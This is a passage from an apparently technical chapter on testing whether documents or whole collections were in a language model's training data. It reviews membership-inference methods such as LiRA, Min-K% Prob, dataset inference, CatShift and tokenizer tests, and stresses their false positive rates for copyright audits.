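Zhang and colleagues give little weight to error rates measured on open models with public training data, because they think such rates apply only to those models. An October 2026 experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, suggests that this view is too strict in one respect and justified in another. They flipped a coin to choose one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, then inserted the chosen documents into a late, 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. For comparison, they used the official version, which was trained on the same data without the insertions. Outsiders normally have no such comparison model.

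For documents inserted once, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.767. The researchers then replaced the comparison model with one that its developer had trained on the same data in a different order, and the AUC was 0.745. A similar model can therefore do almost all the work of the ideal one. Luck in training also mattered little. On text that neither model had trained on, two official runs typically differed by about a third of the average effect of membership. (Both runs started from the same partly trained model, so this says nothing about luck in the much longer first stage.)

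The choice of data mattered far more. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv papers, and it made other arXiv papers more predictable too. The log-probability of papers the researchers had left out rose by 0.042 per token on average, and including a paper raised it by only about 0.023 more. When the researchers compared sets of 13 left-out papers with unused posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger collection would not have fixed this, because the error does not average out.

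A false positive rate from similar models should therefore provide some evidence if those models were also trained on similar data and the unused documents come from the same field as the suspected ones. Outsiders can meet the first condition for OLMo because its developer has published its data and training recipe. For a frontier model, they would need the developer's records.

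## Testing whether one document was in the training data

Some developers of open models publish their training data, so researchers can check how often a membership test correctly tells whether a document was included. On these models, the tests for a single document that need little compute do barely better than guessing. A test that involves training dozens of comparison models takes far more compute and does moderately well.

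### From raw loss to LiRA

The simplest test scores a document $x$ by the model's loss on it, $L(x)$. The tester needs access to the model's log-probabilities and runs the model over the text once. A low loss suggests that the document was in the training data, but it mostly reflects how predictable the text is.

One way to correct for this is to divide the loss by the document's size after compression with zlib, a common program that shrinks repetitive text more than varied text. The score is $L(x)/z(x)$, where $z(x)$ is the compressed size in bytes. Suppose a page of football results has a loss of 2.0 and shrinks to 400 bytes, while an opinion column of the same length has a loss of 2.4 and shrinks to 600 bytes. The column has the lower ratio, 0.0040 against 0.0050, so this test ranks the column as more likely to have been in the training data, even though its loss is higher. The loss is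 an average and the compressed size is a total, so the tester should compare excerpts of similar length.

Min-K% Prob uses only the $k$% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If $S_k$ is the set of their positions, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{t \in S_k} -\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The idea is that an unfamiliar document usually contains a few words that the model thought very unlikely, and that training on the document makes those words less unlikely. For example, two ten-token sentences can both have an average loss of 1 if every token in the first has a loss of 1, while in the second eight tokens have a loss of 0.25 each and two have a loss of 4 each. With $k = 20$, their scores are 1 and 4, so the first sentence looks more like training data. Like the zlib test, this test requires no more access to the model than computing the raw loss does.

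A tester can also subtract the loss of a second model, called the reference model, on the same text. Both models predict a nursery rhyme easily, so the difference is small. Ideally, the reference model's training data would be similar to the suspect model's but not overlap with it, which is hard to arrange because every developer collects much of the same web. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several reference models and found that most worked poorly.

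The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, replaces the single reference model with many. The tester trains some models on data that includes the document and others on data that leaves it out, then records each model's loss on the document. The two groups of losses give two normal curves, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$. If the suspect model's loss is $L(x)$, the score is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(L(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(L(x))},$$

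and here a high score is suspicious. Suppose the average loss on an article is 2.0 for the models trained with it and 2.1 for those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The suspect model has a loss of 1.95, which is 0.5 standard deviations below the first average and 1.5 below the second. The ratio is $e^{(1.5^2 - 0.5^2)/2}$, or about 2.7. The article's loss is therefore 2.7 times as likely if the developer used the article as if it did not.

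LiRA requires log-probability access to the suspect model, knowledge of its design and training procedure, a large pool of similar data and enough computing power to train the reference models. Some of these reference models are trained without the document, and Zhang and colleagues say an outsider lacks this comparison. A version that needs less computing power uses only the models trained without the document and measures how unusual the suspect model's loss on the document would be among theirs.

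### Why the early results looked so good

In 2023 Shi and colleagues introduced a test called Min-K% Prob and published WikiMIA, a set of documents for evaluating such tests. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from 2023 or later. The best published AUC on WikiMIA was 0.84. On a similar set of book excerpts, Min-K% Prob reached an AUC of 0.88 against GPT-3.

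Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, beat the best published results on these and six other datasets without looking at any model. On WikiMIA, they first guessed that a page was a member if it mentioned no dates in 2023 or later. This found 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best membership test found 43.2%. A classifier based only on which words a page contained found 94.7%.

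The word classifier shows that a membership test can score well on these pages even if the model retains no trace of its training documents. The classifier is not a practical alternative, because it was trained on pages already labeled as members and non-members.

Narrowing the gap in dates between members and non-members reduced the problem but did not remove it. In one dataset, the members were arXiv papers of all ages and the non-members were papers from March 2023. Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, which identified 10.6% of members with no false positives. The best membership test had found 5.9% at a false positive rate of 1%. When Meeus and colleagues restricted the members to February 2023, their best test found only 2.5%. Guessing from word choice alone still found slightly more, 2.7%, because what people write about changes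 even within a month. For example, papers from March were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March.

Duan and colleagues avoided the gap in dates by using the Pile, a public dataset with a held-out set from the same sources and period. They tested Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, and repeated the Wikipedia test with non-members from August 2023 or later. The AUCs below are for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

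| Test | Wikipedia, held-out articles | Wikipedia, later articles | GitHub code, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 | 0.678 |
| Loss over compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 | 0.690 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 | 0.683 |
| One reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 | 0.559 |

GitHub was the only one of seven sources on which any test scored above 0.6 with ordinary held-out documents. Every test scored higher on the later Wikipedia articles because they overlap less with the training data. On average, about 14% of their seven-word sequences also appear in the Pile's training set, compared with more than 30% for held-out articles from the original period.

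The researchers produced the same effect without changing the dates. For medical papers from PubMed Central, they kept as non-members only the held-out documents that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. The AUC of the loss test rose from 0.506 to 0.780 with the same model and test. An auditor can therefore conclude little from an AUC without knowing how the researchers chose the non-members.

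Even the Pile's held-out set can mislead if researchers remove held-out documents that overlap with the training data but don't clean the training data in the same way, because the two groups then differ. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK* that a classifier based on words alone could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of up to 0.86 on some versions of the benchmark that Duan and colleagues released.

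*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison using a single training run. Pythia's developers shuffled the training data and saved copies of the model during training. Wang and colleagues took a copy saved before the end of the first pass through the data. They used text from before that point as members and text the model had not yet been trained on as non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups should differ only by chance, and classifiers given only the text scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

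Membership tests that take little compute performed close to chance (an AUC of 0.5) on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The loss, zlib, Min-K% and newer Min-K%++ tests all had AUCs between 0.489 and 0.513. The standard error was about 0.013, so the experiment could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52. That AUC would matter to a privacy researcher but would be of little use to someone trying to show that a document was in the training data. These results are for the data as a whole, so the tests may still work on some kinds of document, such as code.

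### Four thousand models

The tests that need little compute might fail because they are crude, or because a single document leaves little trace in a large model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to find out by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 models on text from C4, a large public collection of web pages. The models were similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and had 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

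For each experiment, the researchers assembled a pool of documents and trained each model on a random half of it. Each document was therefore in the training data of about half the models, so they could test the whole pool with one set of reference models. The random split also removed any systematic difference between members and non-members. They used 128 reference models per attack, because doubling to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

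They first trained models in a fairly standard way, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens per parameter. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues expected attack success to stay roughly the same across model sizes, because they increased the training data in proportion to the model. It varied irregularly, and they did not establish why. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million documents, the larger ones were easier to attack. A frontier model has far more parameters than any of these but also far more training data, so the experiments give no firm basis for predicting how well LiRA would work on one.

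LiRA's result for a particular document also varied between models. Hayes and colleagues converted LiRA's scores into probabilities of membership and compared them across 64 models trained on the same document. For the average document, these probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.14, and most documents had probabilities close to 0.5. LiRA could therefore classify a document as a member for one model and a non-member for another, although both had been trained on it. Longer documents and those with unusual words were easier to detect.

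Even among the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores for one 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not in the training data. LiRA also had advantages that an outsider testing a frontier model would lack, including data from the same pool as the training data and reference models with the same design as the target.

### Why repetition and fine-tuning help

Training on a document lowers the model's loss on that document and on similar text. After one pass through a huge dataset, much of the improvement also applies to documents that weren't in the dataset (non-members). On a second pass, the model has less to learn about language in general, but it trains on each member again, so the gap in loss between members and non-members grows.

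Hayes and colleagues isolated the effect of repeated passes by keeping the total amount of training constant for a 44-million-parameter model. LiRA's AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. For a 140-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on about 524,000 documents, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13.

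These gains in AUC may not give an accuser better evidence, because an accuser has to work at low false positive rates. In the experiment with half the data, the second pass barely increased the number of members detected at low false positive rates, and at some of those rates it reduced the number.

Removing ordinary web duplicates, about 4% of C4, barely changed the average result, with the AUC going from 0.683 to 0.680. Stricter cleaning might have had a larger effect. If a developer deliberately repeats its best sources several times, a tester has a better chance of detecting those sources.

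Fine-tuning often combines repetition with a small dataset. Duan and colleagues point out that earlier successes with membership inference often involved fine-tuned models that had gone through their data more than ten times. Fine-tuning also comes last, and Hayes and colleagues found that documents used late in training were easier to detect, probably because later training partly overwrites the effect of earlier documents. Timing may also have helped Banaei and colleagues, who inserted their documents into a late stage of OLMo's training. If the developer has published the model as it was before fine-tuning, the tester can also use it as a natural reference model.

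### How many accusations are right

Suppose a newspaper tests 1,000 articles, 100 of which the developer used for training. With a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%, the test flags 5 of the 100 articles used and 9 of the 900 others. Only 5 of the 14 flagged articles, or 36%, were in the training data, and the test misses the other 95 that were.

The general formula for the share of accusations that are right, called precision, is

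$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of members among the documents, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If the developer had used 500 of the 1,000 articles, the precision would be 83%. If it had used 10, the precision would be about 5%. Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, so their accusations look more reliable than they would in a search for a few stolen articles.

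Tests that take little compute can also have a true positive rate well below 5%. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the loss, zlib and Min-K% tests found between 0.6% and 1.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. With a true positive rate of 1.6%, the newspaper's precision would be 15%, compared with 10% for articles picked at random. LiRA's precision would also fall if members were rarer. Its list of the 1,000 strongest accusations included 713 members, but the pool was half members. If members made up a tenth of the pool, about 22% of a comparable list would be correct.

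These calculations assume that the tester achieves the intended false positive rate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) shows how hard that is, though it tested models that classify images and shopping records rather than language models. Many earlier studies set the threshold using the suspect model's scores on documents whose membership was already known, which no real accuser could do. Jebreel and Sánchez set it using other models trained on similar data.

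They also trained the suspect models with standard methods that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. On one set of small photographs, these methods cut LiRA's true positive rate from 10.3% to 2.7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Briefly fine-tuning a model already trained on other images reduced the rate further, to 0.5%. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make membership easier to detect, and a developer who does it carefully can leave the tester little evidence.

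With the more realistic threshold, a test on the photographs that was meant to have a false positive rate of 0.001% averaged 0.033%, with wide variation between models. These models were trained to avoid overfitting but were not first trained on other images. Average precision was 91% when 10% of the images were members and 67% when 1% were.

Jebreel and Sánchez then repeated the procedure 12 times, changing only the random seed. LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one repetition but only 367 in all 12. The ranking of images by score was much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between repetitions. The exact error rates may not carry over to text, but Hayes and colleagues saw similar instability in language models. LiRA's scores may therefore be more useful for deciding which documents to investigate than for accusing a developer of using a particular one.

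### A test that uses only the tokenizer

Log-probabilities are hard to get for frontier models, but some developers publish the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so that customers can check their bills. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) test for training data using only the tokenizer. The method works on whole websites, because a single page rarely repeats an unusual string often enough to affect the tokenizer's vocabulary.

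Developers usually build a tokenizer from a body of text by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. After many thousands of merges, the vocabulary contains common words and some odd strings that a few sources used heavily. OpenAI's tokenizers, for example, contain "davidjl", a string from a Reddit user's data.

To test a website, the researchers train 96 comparison tokenizers, some on data that includes the site and some on data that does not. They discard tokens that appear in both groups and measure how far the remaining tokens overlap with those of the suspect tokenizer. The overlap between two sets, $J$, is the number of tokens they share divided by the number in either. The score is

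$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar{J}_{\text{in}} - \bar{J}_{\text{out}}}{2},$$

where $\bar{J}_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar{J}_{\text{out}}$ are the average overlaps with the tokenizers trained with and without the site. Training all 96 took a little over two hours, so an outsider can afford the comparisons that are out of reach for a full language model.

Tong and colleagues tried this on tokenizers they had trained on a random half of 4,133 websites. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about the size of a recent OpenAI tokenizer, the AUC was 0.771, and at a false positive rate of 1% the test detected 34.6% of the sites used in training. For the largest sites, with 800 to 1,200 pages, the AUC was 0.882. These results are much better than those of the tests on language models that need little compute, although a website is easier to detect than an article.

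A commercial tokenizer would probably be harder to test. Its developer may have built it from far more than 2,000 websites, so each site would have less influence on the vocabulary, and the tester would have to guess what the rest of the data looked like. The developer could also remove rare tokens. When Tong and colleagues dropped tokens that appeared fewer than 64 times in the training data, the AUC fell from 0.771 to 0.717.

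A positive result would also be evidence about the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Developers often draw both from the same collection, but they also reuse old tokenizers. OpenAI reused GPT-2's tokenizer for GPT-3, so a website that OpenAI first collected for GPT-3 could not have affected that tokenizer.

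## Testing whether a whole collection was used

A publisher that can't prove a model was trained on any one article may still be able to test thousands of articles together. If training slightly lowered the model's loss on each, the average may show a difference too small to detect in a single article. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test for language models. The test is designed for an arbiter, such as a court's expert, who can obtain log-probabilities from the suspect model and receives two sets of text from the owner. The suspect set is published work that the developer may have used, and the held-out set might consist of unpublished drafts.

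### From 52 weak scores to one p-value

The arbiter first divides each set at random into a part A and a part B. It then runs the suspect model on every text in part A and computes 52 membership scores for each. These include the loss, the loss divided by compressed size, Min-K% Prob and comparisons with small reference models. Others measure how much the loss rises after small changes to the text, such as typing errors or swapped synonyms. Many of the 52 scores are near duplicates.

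The next step is to learn which scores are useful for this kind of text. Swapping synonyms, for example, worked well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts. The arbiter labels the suspect texts 0 and the held-out texts 1, and fits a linear regression that predicts the label from the scores. This gives each score $m_i$ a weight $w_i$, and the combined score of a text $x$ is

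$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{52} w_i\, m_i(x).$$

The arbiter then freezes the weights, computes $s$ for the texts in part B and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts have a lower average $s$ than the held-out texts. The test needs texts that weren't used to fit the weights, because a regression with 52 adjustable weights will always find some difference between the texts it was fitted to, and only a real difference should reappear in part B.

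Maini and colleagues repeat the procedure with ten random divisions and combine the p-values as

$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1 - p_i).$$

The combined p-value is never lower than the highest of the ten. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, so Maini and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 is stricter than it seems.

They tried the method on Pythia models and 20 subsets of the Pile, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts from each subset. For the largest model (12 billion parameters), all 20 p-values were below 0.1, and many were around $10^{-30}$ or lower. For more than half the subsets, about 100 texts were enough. To check for false positives, they split each subset's held-out texts into two groups of 500 and treated one group as the suspect set. None of these 20 tests wrongly identified the suspect set as training data.

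The check has two weaknesses. Even if the real false positive rate were 14%, twenty tests would produce no false positives about 5% of the time. Both groups also came from the Pile's held-out data, so the check could not reveal a difference between the held-out and training data that existed before any training.

The tiny p-values are a reason to suspect such a difference. With 1,000 texts on each side, a p-value of $10^{-30}$ requires the average scores to be about half a standard deviation apart. Such a score would distinguish a single training text from a held-out one with an AUC of about 0.64, yet on the same model Duan and colleagues found a test with an AUC above 0.6 for only one of seven sources. The 52 scores combined may be much stronger than any single score. But Maini and colleagues also mention that the held-out set excludes duplicates of training documents, and filtering only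 one side can make the two sides differ.

### A small difference and a large collection

Suppose that training shifts a score by $d = 0.05$ standard deviations on average. For a single document this is almost useless, with an AUC of 0.514. But the average of $n$ scores varies much less than one score does. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. The expected test statistic is therefore

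$$z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2/n}} = d\sqrt{n/2}.$$

| Documents on each side | Expected z | p-value at that z | Chance of an accusation at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 0.0002 | 97% |

If training caused the shift, the last column is the true positive rate, and a large collection makes detection almost certain. But even if the developer never used the archive, the score could shift by the same 0.05 because the held-out articles are slightly newer or contain slightly fewer quotations. The last column would then be the false positive rate, and the more articles the publisher submitted, the more likely the test would be to wrongly indicate that the developer had used the archive.

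The regression adds to the risk of a false accusation because it can exploit a difference in either direction. If the held-out texts are simpler than the suspect texts, the model will have a lower loss on them, which should count in the developer's favor. But the regression can give the loss a weight of the opposite sign, so that the test counts the difference as evidence that the developer trained on the suspect texts. Zhao and colleagues noticed this problem with machine-written held-out text, which is usually simpler than human writing. They reduced the problem by forcing all the weights to be positive.

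Checking that the two sets look alike is not enough either. In one version of Zhao and colleagues' experiment on a blogger's posts, a classifier given only the text could barely tell the two sets apart (AUC 0.52), but dataset inference still produced a false positive. An AUC of 0.52 corresponds to a gap of about 0.07 standard deviations. If the membership scores differed by that much, the bias would be larger than the one in the table.

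A tester can also overstate $n$ by treating related passages as independent. If she takes $m$ passages from each article, and scores within an article have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ passages count as only about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 20 passages from each of 500 articles and a correlation of 0.2, the 10,000 passages count as about 2,100, and a reported $z$ of 3.5 should have been 1.6.

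Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, show how easily a natural-looking held-out set can produce false positives. They worked with OLMo 2 and with benchmarks, which are sets of questions for measuring a model's abilities. Benchmarks often have a training part and a test part, and the test part seems an obvious held-out set for the training part. The method correctly flagged the training part of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the developer had used. But for all three sizes of the model, it also flagged the training parts of MMLU and DROP, two benchmarks that the developer had not used. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training and test parts differ in difficulty, style or construction.

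The same study found that the method can work when the two sets match. On four subsets of the Pile and four Pythia models, it gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases, with no false positives. In the other four, it failed to detect training text from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

Failing to detect a collection's use does not rule it out, so *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) proposes a separate test for developers who must show that they did not use one. Two capable models that have not trained on a set of documents should rank them in much the same order, from easy to hard, so a high correlation between the rankings would support the developer's denial. But training that made every document slightly easier by the same amount would leave the order unchanged, so this test might also miss light use of the collection.

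### Writing a substitute for the held-out set

Few owners have thousands of unpublished texts that match their published ones. Zhao and colleagues propose using machine-written imitations instead, but the test then depends on how good the imitations are. When they asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the owner's text, a classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

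Their better method is to cut the owner's text into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them and divide them into two groups. They fine-tune Llama 3 8B, an open model, on the first group. They then have the model write an ending for each passage in the second group, given its beginning. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings the held-out set. Each real ending and its generated counterpart share a beginning, which keeps the two sets close in subject and style. The classifier's AUC fell to 0.52.

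The final test checks whether adding the suspect model's scores helps to separate real endings from imitations better than the text alone. For the blogger's posts, the p-value was 0.01 when the model had trained on them and 0.13 when it had not. Zhao and colleagues also tested 16 subsets of the Pile on a Pythia model with a billion parameters, and a threshold of 0.05 gave the right answer every time. Four of the 16 unused subsets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used would have produced four false positives.

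This approach still requires access to the suspect model's log-probabilities. It also assumes that the owner has enough text to train a good imitator and that the text classifier picks up every difference between real and imitated writing that could affect the model's scores.

Zarzecki and colleagues tested the second assumption by limiting the test to 2,000 documents from each of four Pile subsets. The imitations were poor enough for a classifier to spot them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. Across four sizes of Pythia, the test detected none of the 16 cases of real training and gave four false positives, all for unused posts from Hacker News, a technology forum. Zarzecki and colleagues blame the small amount of text. That may not be the only cause, because their imitated endings were 128 tokens long, while Zhao and colleagues kept whole passages to 64 tokens because longer imitations are less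 convincing.

The false accusations disappeared when Zarzecki and colleagues used imitations that Zhao and colleagues had made from nearly all of each subset, and the test detected 7 of the 16 cases of training. A large publisher could perhaps rely on a positive result from this method, but the test often misses real use.

### Using only the text that a model writes

The methods described so far need log-probabilities, which frontier developers mostly withhold. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only the suspect model's replies. It applies to collections of questions and answers, which developers use to fine-tune chatbots.

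The tester takes five open models that did not train on the collection and fine-tunes a copy of each on it. The copies answer most questions much as the originals do, so the tester keeps only the questions for which fine-tuning moved all five models' answers much closer to the answer in the collection. In an earlier trial with GPT-3.5, for example, the model answered "What is a verb?" with a textbook definition. After fine-tuning, it gave the collection's list of examples, including swimming, hiking, roller skating and skydiving.

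The tester then puts the selected questions to the suspect model and compares its answers with those of the originals and the fine-tuned copies. A question counts as evidence of use if the suspect model's answer is clearly closer to the fine-tuned copy's than to the original's for all five pairs. If more than half of the questions count as evidence of use, the tester concludes that the developer used the collection.

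On four popular collections, this method was right about all 80 models that had trained on the collection in question and all 80 that had not. Zhou and colleagues then made the task harder. They split each collection in half, trained models on one half and tested whether the method would flag them for using the other. It wrongly flagged 2 of 20 models for one collection and 3 of 20 for another. It made no errors on the other two collections, or on five further models per collection that had not trained on the data being tested for. Using more reference models removed three of the five errors but left fewer usable questions, often under 50.

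The method assumes that the tester can find capable models that never saw the collection, and that fine-tuning them on it imitates what the developer did. The second assumption is plausible for a collection of questions and answers, which a developer would normally use for fine-tuning, but much less plausible for a newspaper archive that made up a tiny part of pretraining. The majority vote also produces no p-value, so the tester has to estimate the false positive rate from trials on other models. The method can also miss partial use. When the developer had trained on only half the collection, it missed 3 of 10 models for each of two collections.

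*Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CatShift, a method that fine-tunes the suspect model itself through the service some developers sell to customers who want their own version. The tester divides the suspected collection into two parts and fine-tunes the model on one. Before and after the fine-tuning, she gives the model the first half of each document in the other part and records how it continues the text. She then compares how much the continuations changed with how much they changed for known non-members.

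A larger change counts as evidence of training, even though a model has less to learn from familiar text. Xiong and colleagues argue that memorized text is more sensitive to small changes in the weights, so fine-tuning restores what the model had partly forgotten. This explanation is tentative, but the predicted pattern appeared in their experiments. Across 22 subsets of the Pile, CatShift separated training text from held-out text with an AUC of 0.979 on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. With a threshold of 0.1, it detected 15 of the 22 training sets with no false positives. It produced one false positive on each of two GPT-Neo models, which are also open and were trained on the Pile.

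CatShift does not need log-probabilities, but it still needs a held-out set that matches the suspected documents. In the Pile experiments, the known non-members came from the same subset as the suspected documents, and few owners would have such a close match. CatShift also requires that the developer sell fine-tuning for the disputed model and not limit it in ways that hide the effect being measured.

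CatShift's only test on a commercial model was on GPT-3.5 and cost about $156 per collection. The p-value was 0.00006 for books that OpenAI is thought to have used and 0.71 for books it had not used. Those books come from a benchmark on which Das and colleagues beat the best published membership test without looking at any model, so we can't tell from this result whether CatShift detected training or a difference in the kind of book.

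### Detecting a collection without naming its documents

An owner may want to know whether the developer used any of its documents and, if so, which ones. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses the same scores to answer both questions. The method divides each document into chunks. A logistic regression, fitted to documents whose membership is known, then combines several membership scores for each chunk into one. Comparing this score with those of chunks from known non-members gives each chunk a p-value.

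A long paper may have left a trace in only one or two passages, and an ordinary average would bury it. Niu and colleagues therefore score a document with $J$ chunks as

$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \cot(\pi p_j).$$

The cotangent is 0 for a p-value of 0.5, about 32 for 0.01 and about 318 for 0.001. Take a paper with eight chunks, one with a p-value of 0.001 and seven with 0.5. The average p-value is an unremarkable 0.44, but $T$ is about 40, all of it from the chunk with the low p-value. To turn $T$ into a p-value for the document, the tester ranks it among the scores of further non-members, called the calibration documents.

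On arXiv papers and Pythia-6.9B, this method found 15.6% of member papers at a false positive rate of 1%. Averaging the same evidence found 7.4%, and the plain loss test found 4.2%. Unlike the loss test, the method needs labeled members to fit the regression.

For a whole collection, Niu and colleagues compare the distribution of its document scores with that of the calibration documents. Their measure is the energy distance,

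$$2\,\mathbb{E}|U - V| - \mathbb{E}|U - U'| - \mathbb{E}|V - V'|,$$

where $U$ and $U'$ are random scores from the collection and $V$ and $V'$ are random scores from the calibration documents. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The tester then shuffles the documents between the two groups many times and counts how often chance alone produces a distance as large as the real one. Unlike a t-test, this can detect a change in the spread or shape of the scores even if the average stays the same. It is equally sensitive to changes that have nothing to do with training.

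When half the papers in a collection were members, the test flagged about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all or nearly all collections of 100. It was far worse at identifying which papers were members, and found fewer than 10% of them when the expected share of wrong names was limited to 10%. In a collection of 100 papers with 50 members, an auditor could therefore be almost certain that some papers were used in training but name fewer than five of them. Even when every paper was a member, the test identified only 11% to 13%.

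Fine-tuning leaves more detectable traces of its training data. Niu and colleagues tested a small Llama model fine-tuned for two passes over about 90,000 medical questions and answers. They found 53% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, and could identify about 75% in collections that were half members.

A court cannot determine how much of a collection the developer used from the collection's p-value or the list of names. A large collection with a few members can give the same p-value as a small collection with many. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, point out that American fair-use law considers the "amount and substantiality" of what was taken, and they try to estimate the share directly. They generate imitations to serve as known non-members, then treat the suspect collection as a mixture of members and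 non-members and estimate the proportions. For most of the models they tested, the average error was well below 10 percentage points. All of the models generate images, so the method does not yet answer the question for text. The experiments also left out collections with no members, so the method does not replace a test of whether the developer used any of the collection.

### When the comparison documents are comparable

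The error rates that Niu and colleagues promise depend on a condition called exchangeability. It holds if randomly shuffling the scores among the unused documents in the suspect collection and the calibration documents would give an arrangement just as likely as the original. The score of an unused document is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, which makes its p-value valid. The documents need not be independent, but being in the suspect collection must not affect the score of a document that the developer never used.

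Niu and colleagues also calculate how much violating the condition can raise the false positive rate. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference that the violation makes to the probability of any event involving the scores. A test designed for a false positive rate of $\alpha$ can then have a rate as high as $\alpha + \delta$. This bound is useful only when $\delta$ is small, and because $\delta$ covers all the scores at once, tiny differences between documents add up. In the earlier example, a stylistic difference of 0.05 standard deviations raised the false positive rate from 5% to 97% with 10,000 documents on each side. For such a collection, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.92, which would make the guarantee useless.

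A difference in length alone can break the guarantee. When Niu and colleagues used mainly long answers in the calibration set for the medical records, the share of wrong identifications exceeded the 10% limit in collections where a tenth of the records were members.

The arXiv experiment comes close to meeting the condition, because all the papers come from one subset of the Pile. The study of copyrighted books is harder to defend, because its members were published up to 2021 and its non-members are from 2023. Exchangeability concerns only the unused documents. In this experiment those are all from 2023, so the calibration books must be too, and the p-values can be correct for an unused book from 2023.

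They may be wrong for an older book that the developer left out, which is the case that matters in a dispute over such a book. The book may score differently from the 2023 books because of its age, its fame or the number of reviews that quote it. Niu and colleagues warn that differences in time, topic or source can change scores even when a model was not trained on the text. The book study has no unused older books to measure this, so its detection rates combine the effects of training and age.

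The method would have the same problem on a closed model. Niu and colleagues suggest using text published after the model's release as non-members, and old Wikipedia articles and other popular training sources as likely members. A regression fitted to those examples could detect a text's age instead of its membership, and calibration on new text would not reveal the mistake. Unless the owner had marked the collection before publishing it, an auditor would need books from the same years as the disputed ones that were not used in training.

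## Testing whether a model learned from another model's watermarked output

A developer that watermarks its model's output does not need a held-out set to test whether a rival trained on that output, because the watermark key is random and the test's false positive rate is therefore known. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected traces of the watermark in a model they had fine-tuned on a dataset in which only 5% of the text was watermarked.

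### How a model inherits the signal

In the earlier weather example, the green-list watermark raised the probability of "overcast" after "cold and" from 50% to 88%. A second model trained on many such sentences will also become more likely to write "overcast" there, because it can learn this pattern like any other in its training text, without the watermark key.

The preference holds only after those words. After "damp and", which has its own green list, "overcast" may well be red. The second model therefore favours green tokens only after sequences that appeared in its watermarked training text. Most tokens in a page of its ordinary output carry no signal and the rest carry very little, so the usual watermark detector is a poor test.

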